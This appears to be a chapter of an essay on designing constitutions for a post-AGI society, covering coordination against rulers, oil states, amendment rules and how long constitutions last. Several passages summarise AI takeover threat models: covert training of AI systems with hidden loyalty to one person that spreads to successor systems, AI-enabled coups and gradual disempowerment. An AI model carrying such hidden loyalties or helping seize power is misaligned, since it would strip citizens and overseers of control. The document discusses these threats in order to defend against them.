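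The model has a ruler and two groups, A and B. The ruler can respect both groups, rob one and share the takings with the other, or rob both. Each group then decides whether to resist, without knowing what the other will do. Resisting lowers a group's payoff by 1 and succeeds only if both groups do it. The table uses the payoffs from a version that the economists Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui tested in the laboratory for *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (2012). Each cell gives the payoffs of the ruler, A and B, in that order.

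| Ruler's choice | Neither resists | Only A resists | Only B resists | Both resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respects both | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Robs A, shares with B | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Robs both | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |

If the ruler robs A, B gets 9 by staying out and only 7 by helping. B therefore stays out, and A, expecting this, doesn't resist because resisting alone would leave it worse off. If the ruler robs both groups, each would gain if both resisted, but a group that resists alone ends up with 1, so neither may resist if they don't trust each other to join in. The ruler and the two groups together have 22 when the ruler respects both groups and only 19 or 16 otherwise. Even so, a self-interested ruler who meets the groups only once has no reason not to rob them.

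Things can change if they meet repeatedly. Suppose each group resists whenever the ruler robs the other, and if either group ever fails to do so, cooperation ends and the ruler robs both from then on. As in the earlier example of a party that loses an election, let d be the value today of a benefit that arrives one period later. If B stays out when the ruler robs A, B gets 9 now and 2 in every later period. If B helps, it gets 7 now and 8 in every later period. Helping is at least as good when

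7 + 8d/(1 − d) ≥ 9 + 2d/(1 − d),

which simplifies to d ≥ 1/4. Even fairly impatient groups can therefore protect each other.

The two groups can also fail to unite against the ruler. In the same game, it is also a stable outcome for the ruler to rob one group forever with the other's consent. Which outcome a society gets depends on what each group expects the other to do. A written constitution helps by setting out in advance what counts as robbery. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), Gillian Hadfield and Weingast extend this idea to law in general, which they see as a shared standard that lets ordinary people coordinate in punishing those who break it. But a shared standard can't make up for a lack of strength. In *Constitution or Conflict?* (2002), Grossman finds that a constitution can enforce itself only if, among other conditions, no party to a dispute has a big advantage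 in civil conflict.

Cason and Mui's experiments suggest that groups find it hard to cooperate even when cooperation is possible. Students played the ruler and the two groups for money. Rulers robbed someone in 92.5 per cent of rounds when the players changed each time, and in 87.9 per cent when the same three stayed together for a random number of rounds. When the same three stayed together and the two groups could also tell each other privately whether they meant to resist, the rate fell to 53.2 per cent. The message from the group that stood to profit mattered most. Resistance succeeded between 48 and 70 per cent of the time when both groups announced it, depending on the version of the game, but less than 4 per cent of the time when only the victim did.

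Rulers also punished disloyal beneficiaries. In one version, only the favoured group resisted the first robbery in nine games, and in eight of those the ruler robbed that group next. When the researchers shuffled the labels each round so that rulers couldn't tell who had resisted, favoured groups resisted significantly more often. The earlier *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game* (2007) found that rulers who could read the groups' messages used them to choose victims. The players were students competing for a few dozen dollars, who faced none of a real dissident's risks, and results varied widely between sessions. Still, the experiments give a further reason to protect private communication, because a ruler with AI surveillance would know exactly which ally had been disloyal.

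### Democracy as protection against capture

In Weingast's account, citizens respond after a ruler has broken the rules. The political theorist Samuel Bagg thinks the main purpose of democracy is to stop anyone from becoming strong enough to break them safely. *Democracy and the Dispersion of Power* defends democratic institutions on the grounds that, of the available options, they are the least likely to be controlled by one class, group or person, which Bagg calls capture. This defence doesn't depend on elections expressing the will of the people.

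Bagg tests it against a strong rival, the political meritocracy that the theorist Daniel Bell defends, in which capable officials choose their own successors. He imagines that in fifty years China leads the world in solving environmental problems and narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries, while the American Congress remains deadlocked. Bell adds that a meritocracy can borrow democracy's best methods, such as local experiments and panels of randomly chosen citizens. If good results were all that mattered, it would be hard to justify holding elections in such a country.

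Bagg's answer compares meritocratic government with science and with the civil service. Leading scientists, like meritocratic officials, choose their successors, and they passed racist and sexist assumptions down for generations. But no central office controlled every laboratory, so dissenters could find posts and eventually gain influence. Most scientific questions also have little effect on who holds power, which makes science less worth capturing. A civil service is centralised and decides who gets what, but elected politicians can replace the people who run it. Officials who govern a country and appoint their own successors have neither safeguard. Their blind spots can accumulate, and the people who suffer from them can only hope the officials give up power voluntarily. The same would be true of an AI system that ran a government and trained its own successor.

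In *The Dispersion of Power* (2024), Bagg argues that elections are not enough, because they prevent the worst forms of tyranny but can't deliver popular rule in the classic sense. *Avoiding capture*, a review of the book, praises his theory but objects that he writes almost entirely about domination by the very wealthy. This is a serious gap for a post-AGI society, where someone who commanded an automated army could capture the state without being rich.

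### Rulers who need nobody's cooperation

Both theories assume that people who might resist a ruler have some power to do so. Much of that power has come from the ruler's need for them, and AGI could end that need.

*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why democracies arose and lasted. Elites often gave people the vote because they needed something in return. Most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around major wars, when governments wanted soldiers and taxes. Industrial employers later depended on educated workers. Democracies then survived partly because they tended to grow richer, win wars and handle information better than centralised dictatorships. Von Knebel argues that automation threatens nearly all of these advantages. Drones can replace conscripts, machines can replace educated workers, and AI can process the mass of information that Soviet planners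 could not. Elites who no longer gain anything from sharing power may come to see democracy only as a burden.

The review synthesizes other people's findings and doesn't test them itself. It concentrates on cases where elites conceded democracy, largely setting revolutions aside, and some of the links are uncertain. For example, von Knebel cites studies on both sides of whether democracies innovate more. The review also gives little support to the hope that privately owned weapons could replace lost leverage. Across countries, gun ownership has little relationship to democracy. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007 but still needed NATO air power to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi.

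Weingast's table shows what the loss of leverage would do, even if the constitution stayed the same. Suppose joint resistance succeeds only with probability s, and that when it fails the ruler keeps everything and each group is left with 1. In a single encounter, a ruler who robs both groups and faces joint resistance expects 12(1 − s), compared with 6 for respecting them. The ruler therefore does better by robbing them if s is below one-half. A group that joins in resistance expects 7s + (1 − s), or 1 + 6s, compared with 2 if both groups submit. If s is below one-sixth, neither group has any reason to resist. The ruler then has no reason to share with B either, because the only purpose of sharing was to prevent joint resistance.

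### Sudden seizure and slow loss

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes the faster way this could go wrong. Coup plotters have always needed many people to help them or at least stand aside, and AI could remove that need. A head of state might replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone at an AI company might secretly train its systems to be loyal to that employee, and the hidden loyalty could spread as governments and armies adopted the systems and as the systems helped build their successors. Or a handful of people might have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons. The paper recommends clear rules against AI assistance with coups, independent checks for hidden loyalties, and shared access to the most powerful systems.

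Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control without anyone plotting to take it, even if everyone involved acts lawfully and sensibly by their own lights. Economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, staff offices and make and spread ideas. That dependence weakens as AI does more of this. A company that keeps people in jobs that AI could do more cheaply loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that taxes AI firms has less need to please other taxpayers. Each change also makes others easier, for instance when firms use the money they gain from automation to lobby for laws that suit them.

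When someone stages a coup, people can see that a line has been crossed and can expect others to see it too, which gives Weingast's groups the signal they need to act together. A gradual loss of power gives no such signal. A tax office replacing its last 200 clerks with AI is unlikely to set off a strike, and by the time people notice that officials no longer answer their complaints, they may have little left to withhold.

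The two dangers also call for different defences. Dividing command of the armed forces makes a coup harder but doesn't give citizens any economic influence. Giving everyone shares in AI companies might slow the loss of influence but wouldn't stop a general from seizing power with machines that obey every order. The dangers can happen in sequence, and a coup will meet less resistance the longer people's influence has been declining.

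### What oil states can tell us

No country has automated most of its work, so the nearest evidence comes from governments funded mainly by oil. Because a few thousand workers can produce oil worth billions, these governments depend much less on their citizens' labour and taxes.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil was bad for democracy. He compared the democracy scores of 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 with their reliance on oil exports, allowing for differences such as income. He estimated that oil lowered the score of a country as dependent on it as Nigeria or Angola was in 1995 by about 1.5 points on a ten-point scale. He found some support for three explanations: oil governments can buy support with low taxes and generous spending, they can afford strong security forces, and their people are slower to move into education and work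 that help citizens organise. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), he reported that oil producers in the developing world were 50 per cent more likely than other developing countries to have authoritarian rulers.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reached a different result in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They worried that oil exporters might be undemocratic for older reasons, such as a weak state that never developed other industries. So they followed countries over time, with data going back as far as 1800, to see whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They also compared these changes in democracy with those in similar countries without such resources. They found no tendency towards authoritarianism, and in many of their tests resources seemed to help democracy slightly.

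Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that this long view mixes two periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Then governments nationalised the industry and began to receive the money. When Andersen and Ross allowed for this change in Haber and Menaldo's data, oil appeared to hold back democracy in the later period. Splitting data after seeing a disappointing result warrants some suspicion, but this split had a good historical reason and fits the theory, since oil should free rulers from their citizens only if the rulers get the money.

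Norway struck oil in 1969 and is still one of the world's most democratic countries. It had parliamentary government from 1884 and universal suffrage from 1913, so voters already controlled the state when the money arrived. The government saves its oil income in a fund now worth roughly $2 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each resident. Under a rule parliament has accepted, the government aims to spend only about 3 per cent of the fund a year. This is encouraging evidence that an established democracy can own enormous wealth in common. But most Norwegian adults have jobs, and their taxes pay for much more of the state budget than the fund does, so Norway's experience doesn't show whether citizens could govern a state that didn't need their work or taxes.

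The oil evidence therefore gives moderate support to the claim that independent income helps autocrats survive, and weaker support to the claim that it destroys democracies. It also understates the danger from AGI, because even the richest oil state needs human soldiers, police and clerks. The small Gulf monarchies come closest to the automated case, because foreigners do most of the work and can be expelled if they cause trouble, while citizens receive generous benefits. Von Knebel suggests that future rulers might copy this arrangement, and that such autocracies could be the most stable of all because people would like them. Even if well-paid citizens did not want to rebel, anyone the payment system overlooked would have no way to change it.

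### Could democracy outlast the need for workers?

An institution may outlast the conditions that created it. Even if rulers first gave people the vote because they needed mass armies, Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States did so in 1973, and neither took the vote away from anyone because of it. Retired people do little paid work and no fighting, but few governments dare to cut their pensions. People also obey laws out of habit and conviction, and judges, officials and party members who have spent their lives under a constitution may defend it even when they have nothing to gain.

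These examples are only partly reassuring. Both countries still depended on professional soldiers, who could refuse an order to arrest the opposition. Retired people live among relatives who work, and when they vote they can count on officials and soldiers to respect the result. Nobody has yet seen what happens to a population's rights when none of its members work.

Norms also need people to act on them. A judge who believes in the constitution can rule against the government, but someone else has to carry out the ruling. If machines do that work, the outcome depends on whose orders they follow. Von Knebel cites research by Vanessa Boese and colleagues, which found that economic development makes a democracy less likely to start declining but doesn't protect it once the decline has begun. Only about a fifth of democracies that started to decline escaped breakdown. Good norms would probably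 hold for some time after people lost their leverage, and a society could use that time to replace that leverage with something else.

### What could replace the power to refuse

One possible way to spread power is to give everyone a share of the capital that replaces their work. Alaska does this on a small scale by paying each resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and the following year the state's supreme court ruled that residents had no automatic right to it. A dividend gives people income but no control over the assets that produce it, so although Alaskans could still vote against politicians who cut the payment, they had nothing to withhold as recipients.

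Control of computing capacity might give people more leverage, because an automated state couldn't run without it. Suppose ten independent operators each own a tenth of a country's computers. If the government needs 70 per cent of the total to function, any four operators can stop it by refusing to serve it. If it needs only 30 per cent, eight have to refuse. If it needs 95 per cent, a single operator can stop it, and can use that power to blackmail an elected government as easily as to stop a tyrant. The most important figure is the capacity the government needs for its police and army alone. If this is small, rulers could control that capacity themselves and ignore everyone else's computers.

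Armed force therefore needs separate treatment. Rulers who fear coups have often divided their forces. Saudi Arabia, for example, has a national guard separate from its regular army. A democracy could likewise put its automated forces under several commands, with different suppliers and no single office able to update all their software. Suppose each of three forces has a 10 per cent chance of obeying an unlawful order, and a coup needs all three. The chance that all three obey is one in a thousand if their failures are independent, but could be as high as one in ten if the same AI model controls them all. However, divided command can slow a country's response to an attack and might turn a failed coup into a civil war.

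*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey the law even when the people they work for tell them not to. This would replace some of the protection that officials and soldiers have provided by refusing orders. But soldiers sometimes refuse even legal orders, for instance because they have relatives in the crowd, whereas an AI that followed the law exactly would carry out a cruel order once the government had made it lawful. Someone also has to decide what the law is when the government and the courts disagree, and to check that the developer hasn't added exceptions. Such an AI could also refuse a lawful order by mistake.

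### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in the United States in 2026 tested whether a private company could set such limits. The AI developer Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

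*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains the appeals court's ruling. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

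The government had a serious argument. Voters can't remove the managers of an AI company, and an army that needs a supplier's consent in the middle of a war is in danger. These are reasons to hesitate before giving private firms a veto over elected governments. But a government that can punish a supplier for setting limits has removed one of the few parties in a position to refuse.

Whichever side is right, contract terms are a weak guarantee. A company can change its policy or be sold, and the government can switch to a competitor. Suppliers are much like the two groups in Weingast's model, because when the government penalises one, its rivals can gain the business by staying quiet. If a ban on mass surveillance is worth having, legislators should enact it for every supplier, and the courts should enforce it. Voters could then change the ban, but neither a contractor nor a minister could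 drop it alone.

### Turning a distribution of power into a rule

A rule that elections take place every four years is procedural, but a rule that nobody may have too much power looks substantive, because it dictates a result. Bagg's programme mixes the two. In a passage from his book that the University of Münster quotes, he calls for procedural reforms but also for "substantive policies that redistribute power from hegemonic to counter-hegemonic groups", and he gives most weight to organising the counter-hegemonic groups. A distribution of power can still belong in the core if correction would fail without it. But the rule must be one that outsiders can check, because a vague rule would let whoever interprets it break up any organisation they dislike.

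Competition law measures concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares, which is partly based on work Albert Hirschman published in 1945. Ten computing operators with 10 per cent each give 1,000. One with 40 per cent and six with 10 per cent each give 2,200, which is above the 1,800 at which the 2023 American merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated. The index is easy to calculate but misses hidden connections between firms, so ten operators count as separate even if they all run the same company's AI.

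A rule could instead be based on how many people are able to refuse an order. For example, it could require that nobody be able to carry out an order a court has forbidden without the help of at least two other bodies that they can't appoint, dismiss, fund or reprogram. It would apply to armed force, essential computing capacity, public payments and vote counting. Inspectors could test it by issuing a forbidden order in a realistic drill and recording which people and machines obeyed. They could also publish, each year, how many people would have to cooperate for the order to succeed. A steady fall in that number would give early warning of the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

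This version is more procedural than a limit on wealth would be, because it governs how orders are carried out. It applies only to orders that a court has forbidden, so it gives nobody a veto over ordinary reforms. It relies heavily on the courts, so the government must not be able to replace judges at will. The inspectors need oversight too because, as Hanson warns, a body strong enough to restrain everyone else could impose its own values.

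### One office in command

For the subtraction test, suppose a society has free elections, open criticism, a right to leave and a workable amendment procedure, but a single office commands the machines that serve as the society's army and police. The same office runs the computers that pay everyone's income. Shared households discover that they have been receiving too little. A new party takes up their cause and wins the election, but the head of the office declares the result invalid.

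Newspapers can report this and courts can condemn it until the office uses its machines to close them. Protesters have no soldiers to win over. A strike doesn't hurt the office, which can stop the strikers' incomes. By the earlier inequality, a loser this sure of keeping power has little reason to leave. People who emigrate can escape, but the office stays in control. None of the other guarantees can undo the error without violence, and violence would probably fail too, so dispersed power belongs among the core guarantees.

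Only some kinds of dispersal pass the test. If several bodies share command of the armed forces but one can switch off the computers that all the forces use, that body controls all the forces, so the guarantee has to cover essential computing capacity as well as weapons. The courts must be independent because someone has to declare an order unlawful before anyone can know to refuse it. Equal wealth is harder to justify as part of the minimum. Rich people can buy newspapers and influence elections, but while votes still count and the forces obey the law, a majority can tax them. Extreme wealth threatens the core guarantees when its owners can use it to buy control of the forces, the computers or the courts.

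Spreading power does little good without the other guarantees. In the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, nobles shared power so widely that from 1652 a single deputy could end a session of parliament. The peasants had no vote, and for much of the eighteenth century the nobles could hardly pass any reforms. Power has to be spread among bodies that answer to the whole population, in a way that still lets a majority act.

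Timing also matters more for this guarantee than for the others. Voters who have lost a good electoral system can use their remaining freedoms to win it back. But once one office has complete control of automated force, voters have no peaceful way to take that control away, so they have to divide command before machines replace soldiers.

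## How firmly to entrench the guarantees, and how they may be amended

Suppose the founders made the contract for running income payments permanent in the constitution because the contractor would not invest otherwise. Voters later learn that the system underpays shared households. They elect a new government, which takes office unhindered but has no lawful way to change the contract. It can leave the mistake in place or break the constitution, and breaking it for a good reason will make it easier for a later government to break it for a bad one. The core therefore needs a procedure for amending the constitution.

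A party that can amend the constitution by an ordinary vote can use the amendment procedure to destroy the other guarantees, for example by cancelling the next election. But if nobody can amend the constitution, any mistake the founders made in writing the guarantees will last as long as the constitution does. The founders therefore have to decide how hard each guarantee should be to change.

### Grades of protection

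Most modern constitutions are harder to amend than ordinary laws. Many also contain what Hein, in *Constitutional Entrenchment Clauses as Measures of Militant Democracy*, calls entrenchment clauses, which make chosen provisions harder still to amend, or unamendable. The main grades of protection, which drafters often combine, are these:

| Grade | What a change requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary law | A simple majority in parliament | New Zealand's Bill of Rights Act |
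| Supermajority | A larger share of legislators, such as two-thirds | Brazil: three-fifths, in two separate votes |
| Referendum | The voters' consent | Australia: a majority of all voters, and a majority in most states |
| Delay across elections | A vote by a parliament elected after the proposal | Norway: two-thirds of the new parliament |
| Unamendability | No lawful procedure exists | Germany: human dignity and democracy |

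A supermajority requirement stops a party with a narrow lead from rewriting the rules, but it is measured in seats, and a party's share of seats can be much larger than its share of votes. In 2010 Hungary's Fidesz party won about 53 per cent of the vote and just over two-thirds of the seats, enough to amend the constitution alone. A government can also change the membership of the legislature. South Africa's constitution of 1909 protected the voting rights of Coloured people (the official term for people of mixed race) in the Cape by requiring a two-thirds vote of both houses sitting together to remove them. In the 1950s a government that lacked two-thirds enlarged the Senate, filled it with supporters and took those rights away.

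A government can't avoid a referendum by packing a legislative chamber with its supporters. But ConstitutionNet's *Requirements for Constitutional Amendments*, a guide for constitution drafters, reports concerns that referendums protect minorities poorly, since the majority that wants to remove a minority's rights may win the vote.

Delaying an amendment's passage until after another election lets voters first remove the people who proposed it. Suppose a party has a one in ten chance of winning the seats it needs at any election. If the results were independent, its chance of winning them twice in a row would be one in a hundred. The real chance would be higher, because popular parties tend to stay popular and a government can use the years between elections to tilt the second one. Its opponents would still have those years to organise, though.

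Unamendability is the strictest grade of entrenchment. ConstitutionNet's *Limitations to constitutional amendments* warns drafters not to choose it lightly, because even agreement in parliament and strong public support may not be enough to change the clause later.

### Germany and India

Article 79(3) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, is the best-known unamendable clause. It forbids amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the states' participation in making laws, or the principles of Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. According to Schönberger (2009), its framers wanted to prevent another slide into dictatorship with the appearance of legality. In March 1933, with communist deputies under arrest or in hiding, the German parliament had voted to let Hitler's cabinet make laws, with the two-thirds majority that a constitutional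 amendment required.

Because the clause is short and general, judges have to decide what it covers. In its *Judgment of 30 June 2009* on the European Union's Lisbon Treaty, the Federal Constitutional Court said it would review whether European integration respected the Basic Law's "inviolable core". Niedobitek (2009) criticises the court for finding that this core includes Germany's sovereign statehood, so that joining a European federal state would require the German people to adopt a new constitution. The court also kept the final say over such questions for itself. Courts can therefore broaden an unamendable clause through interpretation, and legislators can't reverse this by amendment.

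The Basic Law can still be replaced, because under Article 146 it lapses when the German people freely adopt another constitution. No German government has tried to end democracy since 1949, so nobody knows how well Article 79(3) would work against one determined to do so.

India's constitution contains no such list, but in 1973 its Supreme Court held that Parliament could not amend the constitution in ways that destroyed its basic structure. In 1976, during Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's state of emergency, Parliament tried to overturn this limit by adding two clauses to Article 368, which governs amendments. Clause 4 barred courts from questioning any amendment, and clause 5 declared that Parliament's power to amend had no limits.

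The owners of a nationalised textile company challenged these changes, and the Supreme Court of India struck down both clauses in *Minerva Mills Ltd. & Ors. vs. Union of India & Ors* (1980). It reasoned that a body with a limited power can't use that power to make it unlimited, because a limit it could remove at will would not restrain it. The court added that "the power to destroy is not a power to amend". It rejected clause 4 on the ground that rights are worthless if no court may enforce them.

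Under the Indian court's reasoning, a legislature may not get around a limit on its power by first repealing the limit. Many constitutions leave that loophole open. Article V of the United States Constitution says that no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, but it doesn't protect that guarantee itself from amendment. Some lawyers think one amendment could delete the guarantee and a second could then change the Senate. New Zealand has a similar gap. Changing certain election rules takes three-quarters of its members of parliament or a referendum, but a simple majority could repeal the section that sets this requirement.

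The ruling has two weaknesses as a model. Unelected judges decided what the basic structure was and included their own power of review in it. The court also acted late. In 1976, at the height of the emergency, it had allowed the government to detain people without a hearing. Voters ended the emergency by removing Gandhi in 1977, and she had returned to office through another election by the time of the 1980 ruling. The ruling helped protect Indian democracy from a second emergency.

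### Voting on the voting rule

Constitutions contain "rules about rules", as Ginsburg, Huq and Khaitan put it in *The Entrenchment of Democracy*. This raises the question of which rule should govern changes to the rules. *Choosing How to Choose*, by the economists Barberà and Jackson (2000), asks which voting rules would survive a vote on whether to replace them. It calls a rule that requires s votes for any change self-stable if there is no alternative rule that at least s voters prefer.

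Suppose that 60 of 100 voters prefer an amendment threshold of 51 votes and the other 40 prefer 67. If the threshold starts at 51, the 40 who want 67 are 11 votes short. If it starts at 67, the 60 who want 51 are 7 votes short. Neither group can change the threshold, so the society keeps whichever one it starts with, even if that is 67 and most voters prefer 51.

For other starting points, we assume that each group likes a threshold less the further it is from its favourite. At any threshold from 52 to 60, the larger group has enough votes to lower it to 51, which is simple majority rule. At any threshold from 61 to 66, neither group can move it. Starting at 61 instead of 60 is therefore enough to prevent simple majority rule, and founders who choose a number without much thought may be making a permanent choice.

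In Barberà and Jackson's model, people disagree about thresholds because some expect to want change more often than others. Those who expect to want it often prefer a low threshold. If everyone is equally likely to want change, they all prefer simple majority rule, even in a very conservative society, because each person is more likely to be in the majority than in the minority on any future issue.

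Some societies have no self-stable rule. In one of the paper's examples, three of five voters want a threshold of 2, one wants 3 and one wants 4. When the threshold is 2, the other two can raise it to 3. When it is 3, the three can lower it back to 2, so the rule never settles.

A separate, stricter rule for changing the voting rule can prevent this. Barberà and Jackson prove that majority rule for ordinary decisions is stable in every society if changing it requires unanimity. The more familiar combination of a simple majority for laws and two-thirds for amendments is not always stable, because in some societies more than two-thirds of the voters want to change the ordinary rule. California used to do the reverse, requiring two-thirds of the vote for school bonds but only a simple majority for a ballot measure changing that requirement. In 2000 a measure that passed with 53.4 per cent of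 the vote lowered the threshold for school bonds to 55 per cent.

Barberà and Jackson explain which rules last, but a rule can last without being good. They also assume a fixed population of voters. In the first example, the 60 people who want a lower threshold could get it by adding 22 voters who agreed with them, because they would then have 82 of 122 votes, just over 67 per cent. South Africa's government did much the same by adding senators. If a society gave votes to digital minds, someone could add voters by copying them, so the rules on who may vote need at least as much protection as the threshold.

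### Losing a guarantee and keeping a mistake

A small yearly risk adds up over many years. If a society has a chance p of losing a guarantee each year, the guarantee survives n years with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance of losing the guarantee | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

These figures are for one guarantee. If the core has four, each with an independent 0.1 per cent chance of loss a year, the chance that all four survive a century is only 67 per cent. Making the guarantees unamendable, which may appeal to anyone planning for a thousand years, would remove the risk of lawful repeal but would also make any flaw in them permanent.

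We can compare the two dangers with a simple model. Suppose that each year an amendment ruins a sound guarantee with probability a, or repairs a faulty or missing one with probability b. Over a very long period, the guarantee is faulty or missing for a fraction a/(a + b) of the time. If a is 0.1 per cent and b is 0.5 per cent, that fraction is one-sixth. An unamendable guarantee stays as the founders wrote it, so on average it does better than the amendable one only if they had less than a one in six chance of making a serious mistake. People drafting rules for a society that nobody has yet seen could hardly be that confident about every clause.

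If amendments become ten times easier in both directions, the yearly chance that a sound guarantee is damaged rises to 1 per cent and the yearly chance that a faulty one is repaired rises to 5 per cent. In the long run, a guarantee is still faulty one-sixth of the time. The average wait for a repair falls from 200 years to 20, which matters a great deal to the people living under the mistake, but sound guarantees also fail more often. To reduce the share of time a guarantee is faulty, a procedure has to make damage harder without making repair harder by the same proportion.

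The model also depends on a society being able to win back what it has lost. If it can't, b falls to zero after the loss, and any yearly risk that doesn't shrink eventually leads to permanent failure. The guarantees that are hardest to win back, such as divided command of an automated army, therefore need the strongest protection.

### How long constitutions last

*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), is the largest study of how long constitutions survive. It identified 792 national constitutions since 1789, of which 192 were still in force. The average constitution lasted 17 years, half were likely to end by age 18, and only 19 per cent reached 50. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, gives a median of 19 years. In the interview *Made to Be Broken*, the constitutional lawyer Richard Albert told Leviton that constitutions in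 democracies last 43 years on average.

Elkins and colleagues attribute the constitutions' deaths mainly to the ambitions of presidents and prime ministers. A leader constrained by a constitution can obey it, change it lawfully or get rid of it. If lawful change is very hard and few people will defend the text, replacing it may be the easiest choice. President Getúlio Vargas of Brazil was barred from re-election in 1938, so he declared the constitution void in 1937. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela could not get amendments through hostile legislatures, and they oversaw new constitutions that extended the presidential term. Between the early 1990s and the mid-2000s, presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia obtained amendments that let them run again, and the constitutions survived.

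The data fit this account. The researchers estimated from each constitution's procedures how easy it was to amend, allowing for wars, coups, wealth and other influences. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13 per cent for one that was one standard deviation harder. If the risk were constant, the easier constitution would have about a 0.7 per cent chance of ending each year, and the harder one about 4 per cent. Constitutions also lasted longer where courts could review laws against them, perhaps because judges can adapt an old text by reinterpreting it.

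Norwegians have amended their 1814 constitution 316 times, in 67 different years, according to The Local, even though each amendment has to wait for an election before it passes. The Comparative Constitutions Project's *Norways Enduring Constitution* argues that a fairly low threshold for amendment helps constitutions last, and that people eventually have to replace one that can't adjust. The American constitution, however, is older and very hard to amend. Lepore (2024), in *The Philosophy of Amendment*, describes it as effectively unamendable since 1971 and blames political polarisation and the rise of originalism, the view that judges should follow a text's original meaning.

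The written procedure may matter less than these comparisons suggest. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton found that a country's amendment culture, roughly how accustomed it is to amending its constitution, predicts constitutional change better than the amendment rule does. If so, a country that copied Norway's procedure would not necessarily amend its constitution the way Norway does.

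A constitution can also outlast its guarantees. The Brazilian, Argentine and Colombian constitutions lasted because they gave up a limit on their presidents. Sweden, by contrast, replaced its 165-year-old constitution in 1974 and remained a democracy. *Constitutions Unentrenched* (2016) finds that most democratic constitutions are often revised, which makes them badly suited to entrenching broad principles. Flexibility seems to prevent violent breaks with the past, which a correctable society needs to avoid, but the core guarantees still need protection from the amendments that flexibility allows.

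All of this evidence comes from constitutions that people could break. *Interpreting an Unamendable Text* (2018) observes that no legal text is completely immune from change. Even the strictest clause has depended on judges, soldiers and officials, who could reinterpret it, ignore it or help replace the constitution, and this limited the harm a foolish clause could do. That last resort would disappear if AI systems read the clause exactly as its authors intended and machines enforced it, as in the argument for lock-in. Replacing past constitutions sometimes corrected serious mistakes, so their short lives are not in themselves a reason to entrench the next one more firmly. We also can't learn from history how people fare under a bad rule that nobody can break, because there has never been one. Founders who expect machines to enforce their constitution should therefore be more reluctant than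 their predecessors to make anything unamendable.

### Courts that set term limits aside

A court can remove a guarantee even when the constitution forbids amending it. The Honduran constitution of 1982 barred anyone who had been president from holding the office again, and Article 374 made the ban unamendable. Article 239 immediately removed officials who proposed changing the ban and barred them from public office for ten years. In 2015 the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber set the ban aside, ruling that it violated rights to free expression and political participation, which Honduras had also accepted in human rights treaties. President Juan Orlando Hernández ran again in 2017 and kept his office after a disputed count.

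Bolivia's constitution allowed a president two consecutive terms. In February 2016, 51 per cent of voters rejected an amendment that would have let President Evo Morales run again. The following year the constitutional court let him run anyway, ruling that the limit violated the political rights in the American Convention on Human Rights and that the convention took precedence over the constitution. Morales ran in 2019 and resigned after a disputed count, under pressure from the opposition and the army. In 2021 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the convention, advised that it contains no right to indefinite re-election, and in 2023 Bolivia's court changed its position.

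The Honduran judges had the better argument, at least in part. A constitution that punishes people for suggesting an amendment stops them from discussing a possible mistake in it, which conflicts with the freedom to criticise. But the court could have struck down the punishment and kept the term limit. In Bolivia, voters had just refused, through the proper procedure, to change the limit, so the ruling overrode a decision that was theirs to make.

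Tushnet argues in *Review of Dixon and Landau’s Abusive Constitutional Borrowing* that almost any constitutional change can be an honest reform in some circumstances, so people can't judge its purpose from the text alone. He discusses a Costa Rican decision that struck down a lifetime limit of one term and restored an older, looser limit. Rosalind Dixon and David Landau, who propose their own minimum core for democracy, do not count the decision as abusive, partly because Costa Rica remained solidly democratic. They contrast it with Nicaragua, where the Supreme Court met in the middle of the night to extend Daniel Ortega's presidency, after telling only his supporters on the court about the session.

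Founders could provide that no amendment or ruling that lengthens a term, or allows another one, applies to whoever holds the office at the time. This would avoid the need to judge the motives behind the change. The Twenty-seventh Amendment to the US Constitution similarly delays changes to legislators' pay until after the next House election. A court could still misread the term rule, but only a very strained reading would help the current president.

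### Separating the core from the rest

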